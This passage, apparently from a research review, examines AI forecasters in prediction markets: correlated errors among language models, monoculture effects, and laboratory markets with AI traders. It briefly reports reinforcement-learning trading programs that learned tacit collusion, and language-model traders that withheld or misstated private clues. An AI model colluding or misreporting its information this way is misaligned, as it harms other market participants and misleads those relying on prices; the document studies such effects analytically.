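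Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long such mistakes last by betting at random on 817 Manifold markets between December 2023 and April 2024. They pushed the price up by five points in some markets, down by five in others, and left the rest alone. Their bets contained no information, so their effect should have disappeared if prices reflected only information about the event. The price gap between the raised and lowered groups started at 10 points and was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

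Manifold already had many bots that looked for mispriced markets, but they didn't remove the effect. These markets were easy to move, though. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth a $2 donation to charity. The average market had attracted only 27 traders. Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment with four-point moves in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Prices again moved part of the way back, but a gap remained throughout the observation period of about a week.

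The gap could have lasted even if traders learned nothing from the false prices. In one of Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders ignored the price when forming their beliefs, and the price still moved only about 40% of the way back. Those traders disagreed about the event and had limited money, so their bets did not fully reverse the change.

In markets where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, 47% of the change disappeared within a week, compared with 23% in other markets. This comparison is more relevant to learning, because traders who could check another estimate may have relied less on the Manifold price. But only 9% of the markets had a matching Metaculus question, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and those markets may have differed in other ways.

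If the explanation is right, an outside estimate helps only when it is independent of the market price. If an AI forecaster read a mistaken price on Manifold and mostly repeated it on Metaculus, the mistake would look confirmed. Someone who researched the question without looking at either number would then be more likely to notice the error and have more to gain from betting against it.

### Agreement is not proof of copying

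Many AI forecasts on ForecastBench closely resemble market prices. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found nine sets of forecasts with correlations above 0.99. One anonymous entrant near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts.

A forecaster who never looked at the price could also come close to it much of the time. If a market gives an unlikely event a 1% chance, almost any competent forecaster will say something similar. Half of the questions are priced near 0% or 100%, so a high correlation is easy to get. A forecaster and a market may also reach the same number because both used the same news. Even an entrant who copies the market may have used a live price instead of the one supplied with the question.

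The superforecasters also had the market price on all 90 market questions in their set. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." That forecaster may have copied the price or may have checked it carefully and agreed, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

The same uncertainty applies to the AI systems that matter most, because the paired test covers only the institute's own baseline models and outside entrants do not publish their prompts. Cassi's system might start from the price and correct it, or it might form its own view and then use the price as a check. Both methods could produce the same score on ForecastBench, but they might perform very differently on a question that has no market yet, or in a market that a random bet has just moved.

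The institute could investigate this by asking entrants to forecast each question twice, once with the price and once without. For the forecast without the price, entrants would have to leave it out of the prompt and also block market sites and any news stories that quote their odds, since a system that can search the web could find the price there.

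## How far AI forecasters make the same errors

An AI forecaster that never looks at the market price can still add little if other AI forecasters have already made the same judgment and the same mistakes. The benefit of combining ten AI forecasters therefore depends on their error correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how strongly two forecasters' errors move together across questions.

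### What correlation does to an average

Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate. Each one's error has a variance of σ², and any two errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Averaging divides the sum by N, and so divides its variance by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ²[r + (1 − r)/N]

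As N grows, the second term in the brackets disappears and the variance approaches rσ². This is the error all the forecasters share, so adding more of them doesn't reduce it.

An average of n independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters would do as well as the correlated group:

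n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Error correlation | Ten forecasters count as | A hundred count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula leaves out any bias that the forecasters have on every question, such as saying Yes too often, because a correlation only measures how errors vary around their mean. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, but anyone with a record of past forecasts can estimate and subtract it.

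### Why people would choose the same adviser

Each person becomes more accurate by switching to a more accurate adviser, even if the crowd's average becomes less accurate. Suppose ten people's forecast errors each have a variance of 1, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.2. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of 0.28. An AI forecaster offers everyone the same number, with an error variance of 0.5. Anyone who adopts it halves their own error variance. Once all ten adopt it, their average is the AI forecaster's number, so the average's error variance rises from 0.28 to 0.5.

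*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result about hiring. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

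The result depends on two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The firm that hires second would therefore rather use a new, independent ranking than take the next candidate on the list its rival used. The other condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking was less accurate, because better candidates are left.

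Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should use regardless of what its rival does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. The proof uses an algorithm just good enough that, when one firm uses it, the other does equally well by using it too or by keeping a human evaluator. But a firm with a human evaluator does better when its rival also has one, so both firms do worse when both use the algorithm than when neither does.

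The loss can be very small. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies that ranking's probability by a fixed factor. If the factor is 0.5 for human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, the humans put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. Each firm does better using the algorithm, but when both use it, their two hires are worth 2.47 in total, compared with 2.48 if both had used people. A factor below 0.45 for the algorithm would remove the loss.

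Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the damage is limited for any number of firms and sources of advice. If each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, the firms' best possible total is at most twice what they get when each chooses the advice that suits it.

Any number of people can give the same probability, but only one firm can hire a given candidate. The hiring model fits traders better, because two traders with the same AI forecaster will pick out the same mispriced contract, and the second to arrive will find the profit gone. Traders can lose this way even without the crises or sudden changes that usually make people worry about monoculture.

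### Measured correlations

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of shared errors on forecasting questions. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received each question and its background but couldn't search. Spiro defined the error as the probability minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% has an error of −0.3 if the event happened and 0.7 if it did not.

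The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. By the formula, the three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three answered correctly with near-certainty. The average correlation then rose slightly, to 0.78.

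These models are old, and without search they all lacked the same recent news. Search could make forecasts more independent by supplying that news, or less independent if every model finds the same pages. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kick-off, with and without search. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943.

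Forecasters can give similar probabilities without making the same errors, since any competent forecaster makes a strong team the favourite against a weak one. The models may also have agreed because they read the same bookmakers' odds. The share of their explanations that mentioned odds or markets was 60 percentage points higher when they could search.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered far more models, but on tasks other than forecasting. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set of 12,032 questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. When 20 models rated how well applicants fitted job descriptions, their differences from human ratings were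 also correlated.

In all three datasets, more accurate models had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for models being from the same company. If this holds for forecasting, the best models from several companies will be less varied than you would expect from the number of companies. Part of the pattern could come from the questions. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and where an answer key is mistaken, accurate models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

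In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answer trivia questions by betting in a market that used Hanson's rule. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were about equally accurate, and none did better than one copy answering alone. Across four small models from different developers, the average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. With a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

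Begin and colleagues also looked for the cause by comparing published versions of one family of models from each stage of training. Developers usually train a model first to imitate good answers and then to favour the answers that people or another model preferred. The second stage, preference training, raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. A plausible reason is that it concentrates a model's answers on the ones its judges liked most, so repeated runs differ less.

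The comparison between training stages is good evidence about cause, because little else changed between them. But these correlations may be larger or smaller in forecasting. The models were small, each question had one true and one false answer, and the questions came from a test designed around common misconceptions, which models trained on the same internet text are likely to share.

Other kinds of forecasting models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) finds that models for forecasting infectious diseases fall into a few families, and that error correlations within a family are often above 0.95. Even without AI, scientists who start from similar data and methods can produce models that make similar errors.

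### How the outcome inflates a correlation

Spiro's 0.77 seems to show that the three models think alike. However, part of any correlation calculated this way comes from the events themselves.

Suppose an event really has a 50% chance, and two good forecasters give probabilities that differ from 50% only by small independent mistakes with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the event happens, both have errors near −0.5. If it doesn't, both have errors near 0.5. Each error has a variance of 0.25 from the outcome and 0.01 from the forecaster's own mistake, and the outcome also gives the two errors a covariance of 0.25. Their correlation is therefore

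0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96

Averaging ten such forecasters removes 90% of the variance of their own mistakes and lowers their expected Brier score from 0.26 to 0.251, when the best possible score is 0.25. The ten would count as only 1.04 forecasters under the formula, which wrongly suggests that the other nine are almost useless.

The better the forecasters are, the more this measure exaggerates how alike they are. Even if they shared no mistakes, the correlation would be 0.74 if their own mistakes had a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.99 if the standard deviation were 0.05.

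Spiro's figures allow a rough correction. The Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Given what the crowd knew, unpredictable outcomes can't account for much more than 0.084 of the models' squared error. Subtracting 0.084 from the variances and covariances of the models' errors lowers the average correlation from 0.77 to about 0.53, assuming that the surprises in the outcomes were unrelated to the models' own mistakes. If the outcomes were more predictable than the crowd's score suggests, the true correlation lies between 0.53 and 0.77.

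The models shared errors, though fewer than the raw figure implies. Ten forecasters with an error correlation of 0.53 would count as 1.7 independent forecasters instead of 1.3. Some of the remaining correlation comes from news that the crowd had read and the models had not, which a model with search could find.

A person's errors can also correlate strongly with a model's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's forecasts on ForecastBench questions with GPT-5's and found an error correlation of 0.963. The shared outcome inflates this number too, so it doesn't show that people and GPT-5 are nearly interchangeable. There may also be a problem with the data, because the people's average squared error was 0.514, about twice what they would have got by answering 50% every time. When people and GPT-5 instead predicted the size of effects in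 43 social science experiments, the error correlation was only 0.216.

### A fair comparison with people

Spiro compares the models' correlation of 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds, from a 2014 psychology paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. But a raw correlation depends on how predictable the questions are and how accurate the forecasters are. The people and the models answered different questions, so the gap doesn't measure how much more independent people are.

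A fair comparison would have people and AI forecasters work alone on the same questions, at the same time and with access to the same sources. It would compare groups of similar accuracy and measure disagreement in a way that doesn't depend on the outcome.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, set out such a measure, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby derived in 1994. For any one question,

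squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

If two people say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is ten points from their average of 70%, so the formula's last term is 0.01. The average forecast has a squared error of 0.09, which is 0.10 minus 0.01. The formula extends the earlier one, for mixing a forecast with the market price, to any number of forecasters.

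The last term measures the group's diversity, and luck in the outcome can't affect it. People who answer at random disagree a great deal, so a large value isn't good in itself. A difference in diversity between groups means little unless their average errors are similar.

Neither Spiro nor Byun and Wilder make this comparison. FutureEval comes closer than ForecastBench to supplying the data, because its Pros and bots answer the same questions. But the Pros' discussions probably make their forecasts more alike. Metaculus could measure both groups' diversity on the same questions if it asked each Pro for a private forecast before the discussion began. It is plausible that AI forecasters are more alike than people, but nobody knows yet by how much.

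### What pooling gains in practice

The gain from pooling is easier to observe than the correlation between errors. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with a search tool improved the Brier score from 0.152 for a single run to 0.142. If that single run was typical, Krogh and Vedelsby's formula implies that runs usually lay about ten percentage points from their average. Averaging more runs would gain very little, because averaging ten already removes 90% of the variation between runs.

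In the World Cup study, averaging the seven models improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047. The score adds the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win, so it runs from 0 to 2. The small gain implies that the models' probabilities were usually about four percentage points from their average. Schröder and colleagues could not distinguish the average's accuracy from that of any single model. Using different models therefore doesn't guarantee much disagreement. This doesn't show that seven companies' models are more alike than ten runs of one model, because the results for the two groups concern different questions.

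Metaculus compared bot teams of different sizes with the Pro team in the spring 2026 season. It started with the best bot, which scored −4.51 on its own (zero would be a tie), and added the others in order of rank. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The team of four did best, but the differences among these teams could easily be luck. Scores got worse beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

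Shared errors alone can't explain the decline. Under the formula for the variance of an average, adding an equally accurate forecaster never makes the average worse, however strongly its errors correlate with the others'. The larger teams also had less accurate members on average, since the 50th bot was a weaker forecaster than the fifth.

The weaker bots' larger errors alone don't readily explain the decline either. Suppose the ten best bots each have an error variance of 1 and the next forty each have a variance of 2. If all their errors were independent, adding the forty would lower the variance of the average forecast from 0.10 to 0.036. The weaker bots would make the average less accurate only if their error variance were more than six times that of the top ten. But if every pair of bots had an error correlation of 0.5, adding the forty would raise the variance of the average from 0.55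 to 0.90.

The most likely explanation is therefore that the weaker bots made larger versions of the same mistakes. Metaculus used the median on yes-or-no questions, so a few extreme forecasts could not have moved the team's forecast far. But some of the 173 bots may have been inaccurate enough to make the team's forecast worse even if their errors were independent. Metaculus could separate the two effects by comparing small and large teams drawn at random from bots with similar scores. Any difference between the teams would then come from how much the bots' errors overlap.

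The small teams' scores are weaker evidence about shared errors. When forecasters are equally accurate, a team of two gets half of the possible gain from averaging and a team of ten gets 90%, however correlated their errors are. FutureEval's teams did not clearly improve from two bots to ten, perhaps because each added bot was slightly weaker, or because 99 questions were too few to detect an improvement.

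### Ways to make forecasts differ

Users can lower the correlation between copies of a model without improving the pooled forecast. The simplest way is to raise the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy fell only slightly, from 71% to 69%. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, making ten copies equivalent to 3.4 independent forecasters, but accuracy fell to 62%.

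A higher effective number of forecasters can be misleading because it can rise without reducing the lower bound on the average's variance, rσ². A higher temperature adds independent noise, which raises each forecaster's variance, σ², and lowers the correlation, r, in the same proportion, so rσ² stays the same. Averaging then removes the added noise but not the error that all the copies share.

Begin and colleagues also gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or expert in the subject, and compared them with copies that had identical instructions or a spread of temperatures:

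| Ten copies of one model | Error correlation | Count as | Market accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instructions and temperature | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
| Spread of temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.0 | 73.2% |

Assigning roles did better than changing the temperature here, but the differences in accuracy are within the margin of error. In Byun and Wilder's experiment on ForecastBench, instructing GPT-5 to argue against the obvious view cut the correlation between its errors and people's from 0.963 to 0.498. This barely improved the combined human and GPT-5 forecasts, which had a squared error of 0.153, compared with 0.154 under the ordinary instruction.

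Models from different developers differ in training in ways that a prompt can't create. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had them forecast 202 Metaculus questions. Each model then read the others' forecasts and reasons and could revise its own. In mixed groups whose models all had the same background material, this step reduced log loss, a measure of error in which confident mistakes count heavily, from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

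That improvement was about 4%, and Schneider and Schramm did not correct for testing four arrangements. They had also expected groups to gain more when each member had different background material, but found no clear sign of it. The material hadn't made the models more accurate, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether AI forecasters with different useful information would make a better group.

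Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for the best combination of forecasts from five models: GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, and an open OpenAI model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They tried all 101 ways of choosing five forecasts, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok.

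Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The maker of the bot that came 11th in FutureEval's spring season also included Grok because its forecasts correlated only weakly with those of other models.

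The model that Mantic had trained on how events turned out was the second hardest to replace. Begin and colleagues found that training on people's preferences makes copies of a model more alike, so the effect of further training may depend on what the model learns to do. However, Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions that they used to score it, so its lead would probably shrink on new questions. They also give no margins of error.

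In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing models before looking at their forecasts. They sorted 25 models into three groups by how similar their written reasoning was on 350 unrelated tasks, then took the most typical model from each group. On 100 yes-or-no forecasting questions, the majority vote of these three models was right 81 times, and the vote of all 25 was right 80 times. On a second set of 100 questions, with a different scoring system, the three scored 0.302 and the 25 scored 0.296.

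These differences are too small to show that the three models were more accurate, but running them cost about 80% less. With another common sorting method, the three typical models got 83 of the yes-or-no questions right but scored only 0.270 on the second set. Under both methods, choosing the least typical models from each group did worse on the second set than the vote of all 25. A model can be unusual because it reasons badly, so a useful addition to a pool has to be reasonably accurate as well as different. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) argues that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a pool more than a stronger one whose forecasts duplicate those already in it.

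Nobody chooses the participants in a public market. Begin and colleagues suggest that trading platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider making traders disclose which model they use. With disclosure, other traders would know if fifty accounts ran the same model, and could treat the accounts' agreement as little more than one opinion.

Nobody has shown that disclosure makes pooled forecasts more accurate. It could be used to give each kind of model a single vote, however many participants run it. When Chetlapalli and colleagues gave each of their three groups one vote, the result was right on 79 or 81 of the yes-or-no questions, depending on how they sorted the models, compared with 80 for an ordinary vote. It scored lower than the ordinary vote on the second set. A model's name is also an imperfect guide to its errors, because two bots that run GPT-5.2 may read different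 sources and disagree, and bots from rival companies may read the same article and make the same mistake.

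## Laboratory markets with AI traders

In a laboratory market, the experimenter gives each participant a private clue and knows what all the clues imply together, so the experimenter can measure how much of that information the price reflects. In a public market, an outsider rarely knows what each trader has read, or what the price would be if it reflected everything the traders know.

In *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) analyzed 664 experimental markets with human traders from five studies. Prices contained almost all of the public information but less than half of the private information. Traders with only public information therefore had almost no advantage over the price, while private information usually kept some of its value.

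Private information can stay out of a price for two reasons. Traders who have it may hold back, like the insider in Kyle's model, to avoid moving the price against themselves. Other traders may fail to work out from the trades what the informed traders know. Researchers have tested AI traders for both behaviors.

### Learning from other traders

Galanis tested whether AI traders can learn from each other's trades. In each market, three language models took turns trading under Hanson's rule, each starting with £1,000. The contract paid £1 if a company's profits exceeded a target, which depended on whether sales had been high in each of three countries. The traders knew how sales determined profits and which countries each trader had private information about.

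In the version that Galanis calls Hard, the contract pays only if all three answers are Yes, which they are. Each trader knows one answer. The first sees a Yes, and the other two answers each have a 50% chance of being Yes, so the first trader moves the price to 0.25. The second trader can tell from this price that the first answer is Yes, because a No would have made the contract worthless. The second trader also has a Yes, so the chance of a payout is now 50%, and the second trader moves the price to 0.50. The third trader can tell from these two moves that the first two answers are Yes, also has a Yes, and moves the price to 1.

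The Very Hard version requires more steps. The contract pays if exactly two of three answers, A, B and C, are Yes. The first trader knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. All three answers are Yes, so the contract is worthless, but no trader can tell this from the two answers they know.

The first trader sees that B and C are both Yes but doesn't know A, and so moves the price to 0.50. If B and C had both been No, the first trader would have known the contract was worthless and moved the price to 0, so everyone can infer from the 0.50 price that at least one of them is Yes. The second trader sees that A and C are Yes, still can't tell what B is, and leaves the price at 0.50.

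The third trader, who doesn't know C, has to consider what would have happened if C were No. The second trader would have known that B and C weren't both No, concluded that B was Yes, and raised the price to 1 because exactly two answers were Yes. The price stayed at 0.50, so the third trader has to infer that C is Yes and the contract is worthless.

Fully rational traders would eventually reach the right price in every version. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Another 576 markets in April used three of the strongest models then available: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The "winning side" below is Yes if the contract pays and No if it doesn't.

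| Version | Contract pays if | True answers | Median price of winning side, January | Price within 0.1 of true value, January | Price within 0.1 of true value, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are Yes | Three Yes | almost 1 | 69% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are Yes | Two Yes, one No | almost 1 | 69% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are Yes | Three Yes | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very Hard | Exactly two are Yes | Three Yes | 0.50 | 19% | 17% |

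The stronger models did best in the Medium version, which needs the least inference because the last trader sees the one No and knows from it alone that the contract is worthless. This version resembles a real market in which one person has the decisive fact and makes the price accurate by trading on it. The weaker models' failures in this version must have had causes other than poor inference, such as misreading the instructions or placing the wrong order.

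In the Very Hard version, the stronger models were right no more often, but they made different mistakes. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong answer fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended near 0.50 rose from 38% to 66%. Traders lose less money when a market ends near 0.50 than when it ends near the wrong answer, but a price near 0.50 gives no information about which answer is right.

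The Very Hard version is a disguised form of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see whether everyone else's face is dirty, but not their own. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none of them seems to have recognised it in the market.

Galanis compares the models' limit with experiments in which most people manage about two steps of reasoning about what others know, but the comparison is only approximate because those people were playing other games. Each version also used the same true answers every time, which could make some teams look more accurate than they were. For example, teams of weaker models drifted towards a price of about 0.75 in both the Hard and the Very Hard versions, although the contract was worth 1 in the Hard version and 0 in the Very Hard version.

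### Talk, planning and ability

Galanis also varied the number of rounds (three, six or nine), whether traders could post public comments, and whether they were prompted to maximise profit over all rounds or only the current one. None of these made prices detectably more accurate. The starting price made no difference on average, but in the Very Hard version, the least accurate markets did even worse when they started closer to the truth.

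The three traders could have solved every version by sharing their clues in comments, because the clues together settle the answer. But the models kept much of their reasoning to themselves, averaging 84 words in their private notes and 40 in their public comments. They revealed their clues more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where the trader in round 6 still had another turn. The first and second traders were no more open on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. This suggests that the models were reacting to the rounds that the prompt listed as possible endings and weren't planning ahead.

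Galanis ran another 1,728 markets, giving the models a summary of the first results. This didn't make prices more accurate either, and the models withheld or misstated their clues more often.

The January models scored from 7 to 46 on a published index of general AI capability. Teams with a higher average score made smaller errors overall, mainly because their prices less often approached 0 when the contract was worth 1, or 1 when it was worth 0. In the median market, they were hardly more accurate than lower-scoring teams.

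A trader's profit rose by about £14 for each point of its own ability and fell by £11 for each point of its team's average ability. If one trader in a team of three improves by a point, the average rises by a third of a point, so that trader gains about £10 and each of the other two loses nearly £4. If all three improve by a point, each gains about £3, because the market's sponsor pays for more accurate prices. But the average trader lost £46, and only one of the eight models, Gemini 3 Flash, made a profit.

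Mixed teams provide only weak evidence that diversity reduces errors. A wider range of ability within a team was associated with smaller errors in the worst fifth of markets, but not in the average or median market. January had only four mixed teams, and their members always traded in the same order, so Galanis couldn't separate the effect of mixing models from that of which model traded last. The measure also covers only differences in ability, so it doesn't show whether models from different companies made different mistakes.

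### Programs that learn to hold back

Traders with the same information could make more money by agreeing to trade less. In Kyle's model, ten competing traders could raise their combined profit from 0.287 to 0.5 by splitting the order a single insider would place, and the price would then move only halfway to the true value. But each trader would be tempted to order more than their share, which usually keeps the price closer to the true value.

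Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, find that trading programs can overcome it without communicating. Their programs use reinforcement learning and aren't language models. They try different orders many times and increasingly choose the ones that have made the most money. Nobody told them to cooperate, but they earned higher profits than competing traders would.

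One of the two ways the programs did this was through a price trigger. Each program traded cautiously as long as the price stayed within the range that cautious trading would produce. If the price moved further, the programs traded aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profit, and so they learned not to order too much. This worked only when there was little noise trading, because otherwise the programs couldn't distinguish a rival's large order from a random one.

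The other way arises from a flaw in how the programs learn, and needs no threat. A large order can lose money if noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way. After such a loss, a program may underrate large orders and stop trying them, so it never discovers its mistake. If all the programs learn by the same method, they all become too cautious. This is a form of monoculture because the programs share the flaw, though they may hold different opinions about the asset.

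In both cases, less of the programs' information reaches the price. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, since the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is strongest for the second mechanism, where the programs are only making the same error. Whether the behaviour counts as collusion matters for deciding if anyone has broken the law, but it doesn't change how much information the price loses.

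It is unclear how far this applies to AI forecasters. The programs repeatedly met the same rivals in the same kind of market, whereas a language model that trades on an election and then on a court case gets no such training. Galanis's models also showed little of the planning that a price trigger seems to require. But a company could train a language model on the profits from its trades, and it might then learn to hold back in a similar way.

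### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Herding means copying other traders instead of acting on your own information. It can be sensible, because several people's trades may reflect more information than you have, but it keeps your information out of the price.

Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a herding experiment that two economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a clue that is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another, and a market maker adjusts the price after each trade. In one treatment, the market maker knows that the traders have clues, so the price adjusts fully and traders should always follow their own. In the other, the market maker thinks the traders probably have no information, so the price adjusts too slowly and copying can pay. Hansen and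 Lee averaged the results of four models:

| | Professionals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| **Price adjusts fully** | | |
| Followed their clue, whether good or bad | 46% | 61% |
| Bought or sold regardless of their clue | 19% | 9% |
| **Price adjusts slowly** | | |
| Followed their clue, whether good or bad | 51% | 97% |
| Bought or sold regardless of their clue | 12% | 0% |

The models never herded, even though copying earlier traders would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions when the price adjusted slowly. In one market, the earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 reasoned that it should sell because a bad clue made the asset worth 30 on average. But given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 83 on average even with a bad clue, so selling would lose an average of 21.

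The models herded less than people largely because they ignored what other traders' actions revealed, a weakness that also appears in Galanis's harder markets. Ignoring this information also led them to trade against the crowd when the price adjusted fully. Once purchases had pushed the price above 70, a model that looked only at its own clue would sell whether the clue was good or bad.

Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would be profitable. The models herded in 47% of their decisions, although herding was the best choice in 82%, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A real trading firm would not know when to give this instruction.

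An experiment outside finance found the opposite, with models following the crowd more than people did. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models choose among 48 newly written songs. Each agent picked four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing these counts changed the models' overall choices about nine times as much as similar counts had changed people's in an earlier study, or four times as much when the most popular songs were listed first. Early favourites also kept their lead more often than among people.

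The ratios are rough because the human participants had listened to different songs and downloaded them. The two experiments also gave agents different reasons to copy. Each purchase in a market raises the price for the next buyer, but a song's popularity doesn't make it harder to recommend. The agents in the song experiment had only titles to go on at first, so the counts were often their most useful information.

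The form of the information may matter too. Models may copy opinions they can read directly, as in the song counts, but overlook those they would have to infer from a list of trades. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), describes another experiment that fits this idea, in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. If the idea is right, AI forecasters that read commentary and market odds could herd more than Hansen and Lee's results suggest.

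### Moving together without copying

AI traders can make the same trades without observing each other, because they interpret the same facts in the same way. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, found less variety among models than among people in laboratory markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that the models also ended with more similar wealth. Prices in those markets stayed near the asset's true value, while people in such experiments tend to produce bubbles. However, the models were given the expected dividends and interest rates, so they could calculate the true value.

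Other experiments did produce bubbles. According to Galanis, the markets in *Machine Spirits* (2026) ranged from accurate pricing to speculative bubbles, and advanced models learned to exploit simpler ones. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI traders in a classic bubble experiment had many of the known biases of human investors, but acted on their stated expectations more consistently than people do. How models interpret the same public facts evidently depends on the model and the set-up.

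Whether similarity among AI traders does harm depends partly on whether their shared interpretation is right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who ordered at random. This is a weak comparison, because almost any trader who knew something about the value would have improved on random orders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulated market in which models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced the asset together, and more capable models behaved more alike.

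Similar behaviour can also do harm when nobody is misinformed. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) used a game in which each player chooses one of two sides and the smaller side wins. It measured how unevenly the players split, on a scale where random choices give 1. With one frontier model among weaker ones, the figure was 0.89, slightly more even than random. With six, it was 1.60, because the frontier models tended to crowd onto the same side. They did this less when every player was a frontier model.

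### From the laboratory to real markets

Galanis's traders knew who had which information and that the clues together determined the answer. Real traders often don't know whether anyone has private information, which makes it harder to learn from a price. But in a market with thousands of traders, a few who notice a mistake and have enough money can correct it. In a market of three, nobody else can correct the price if the last trader reasons badly.

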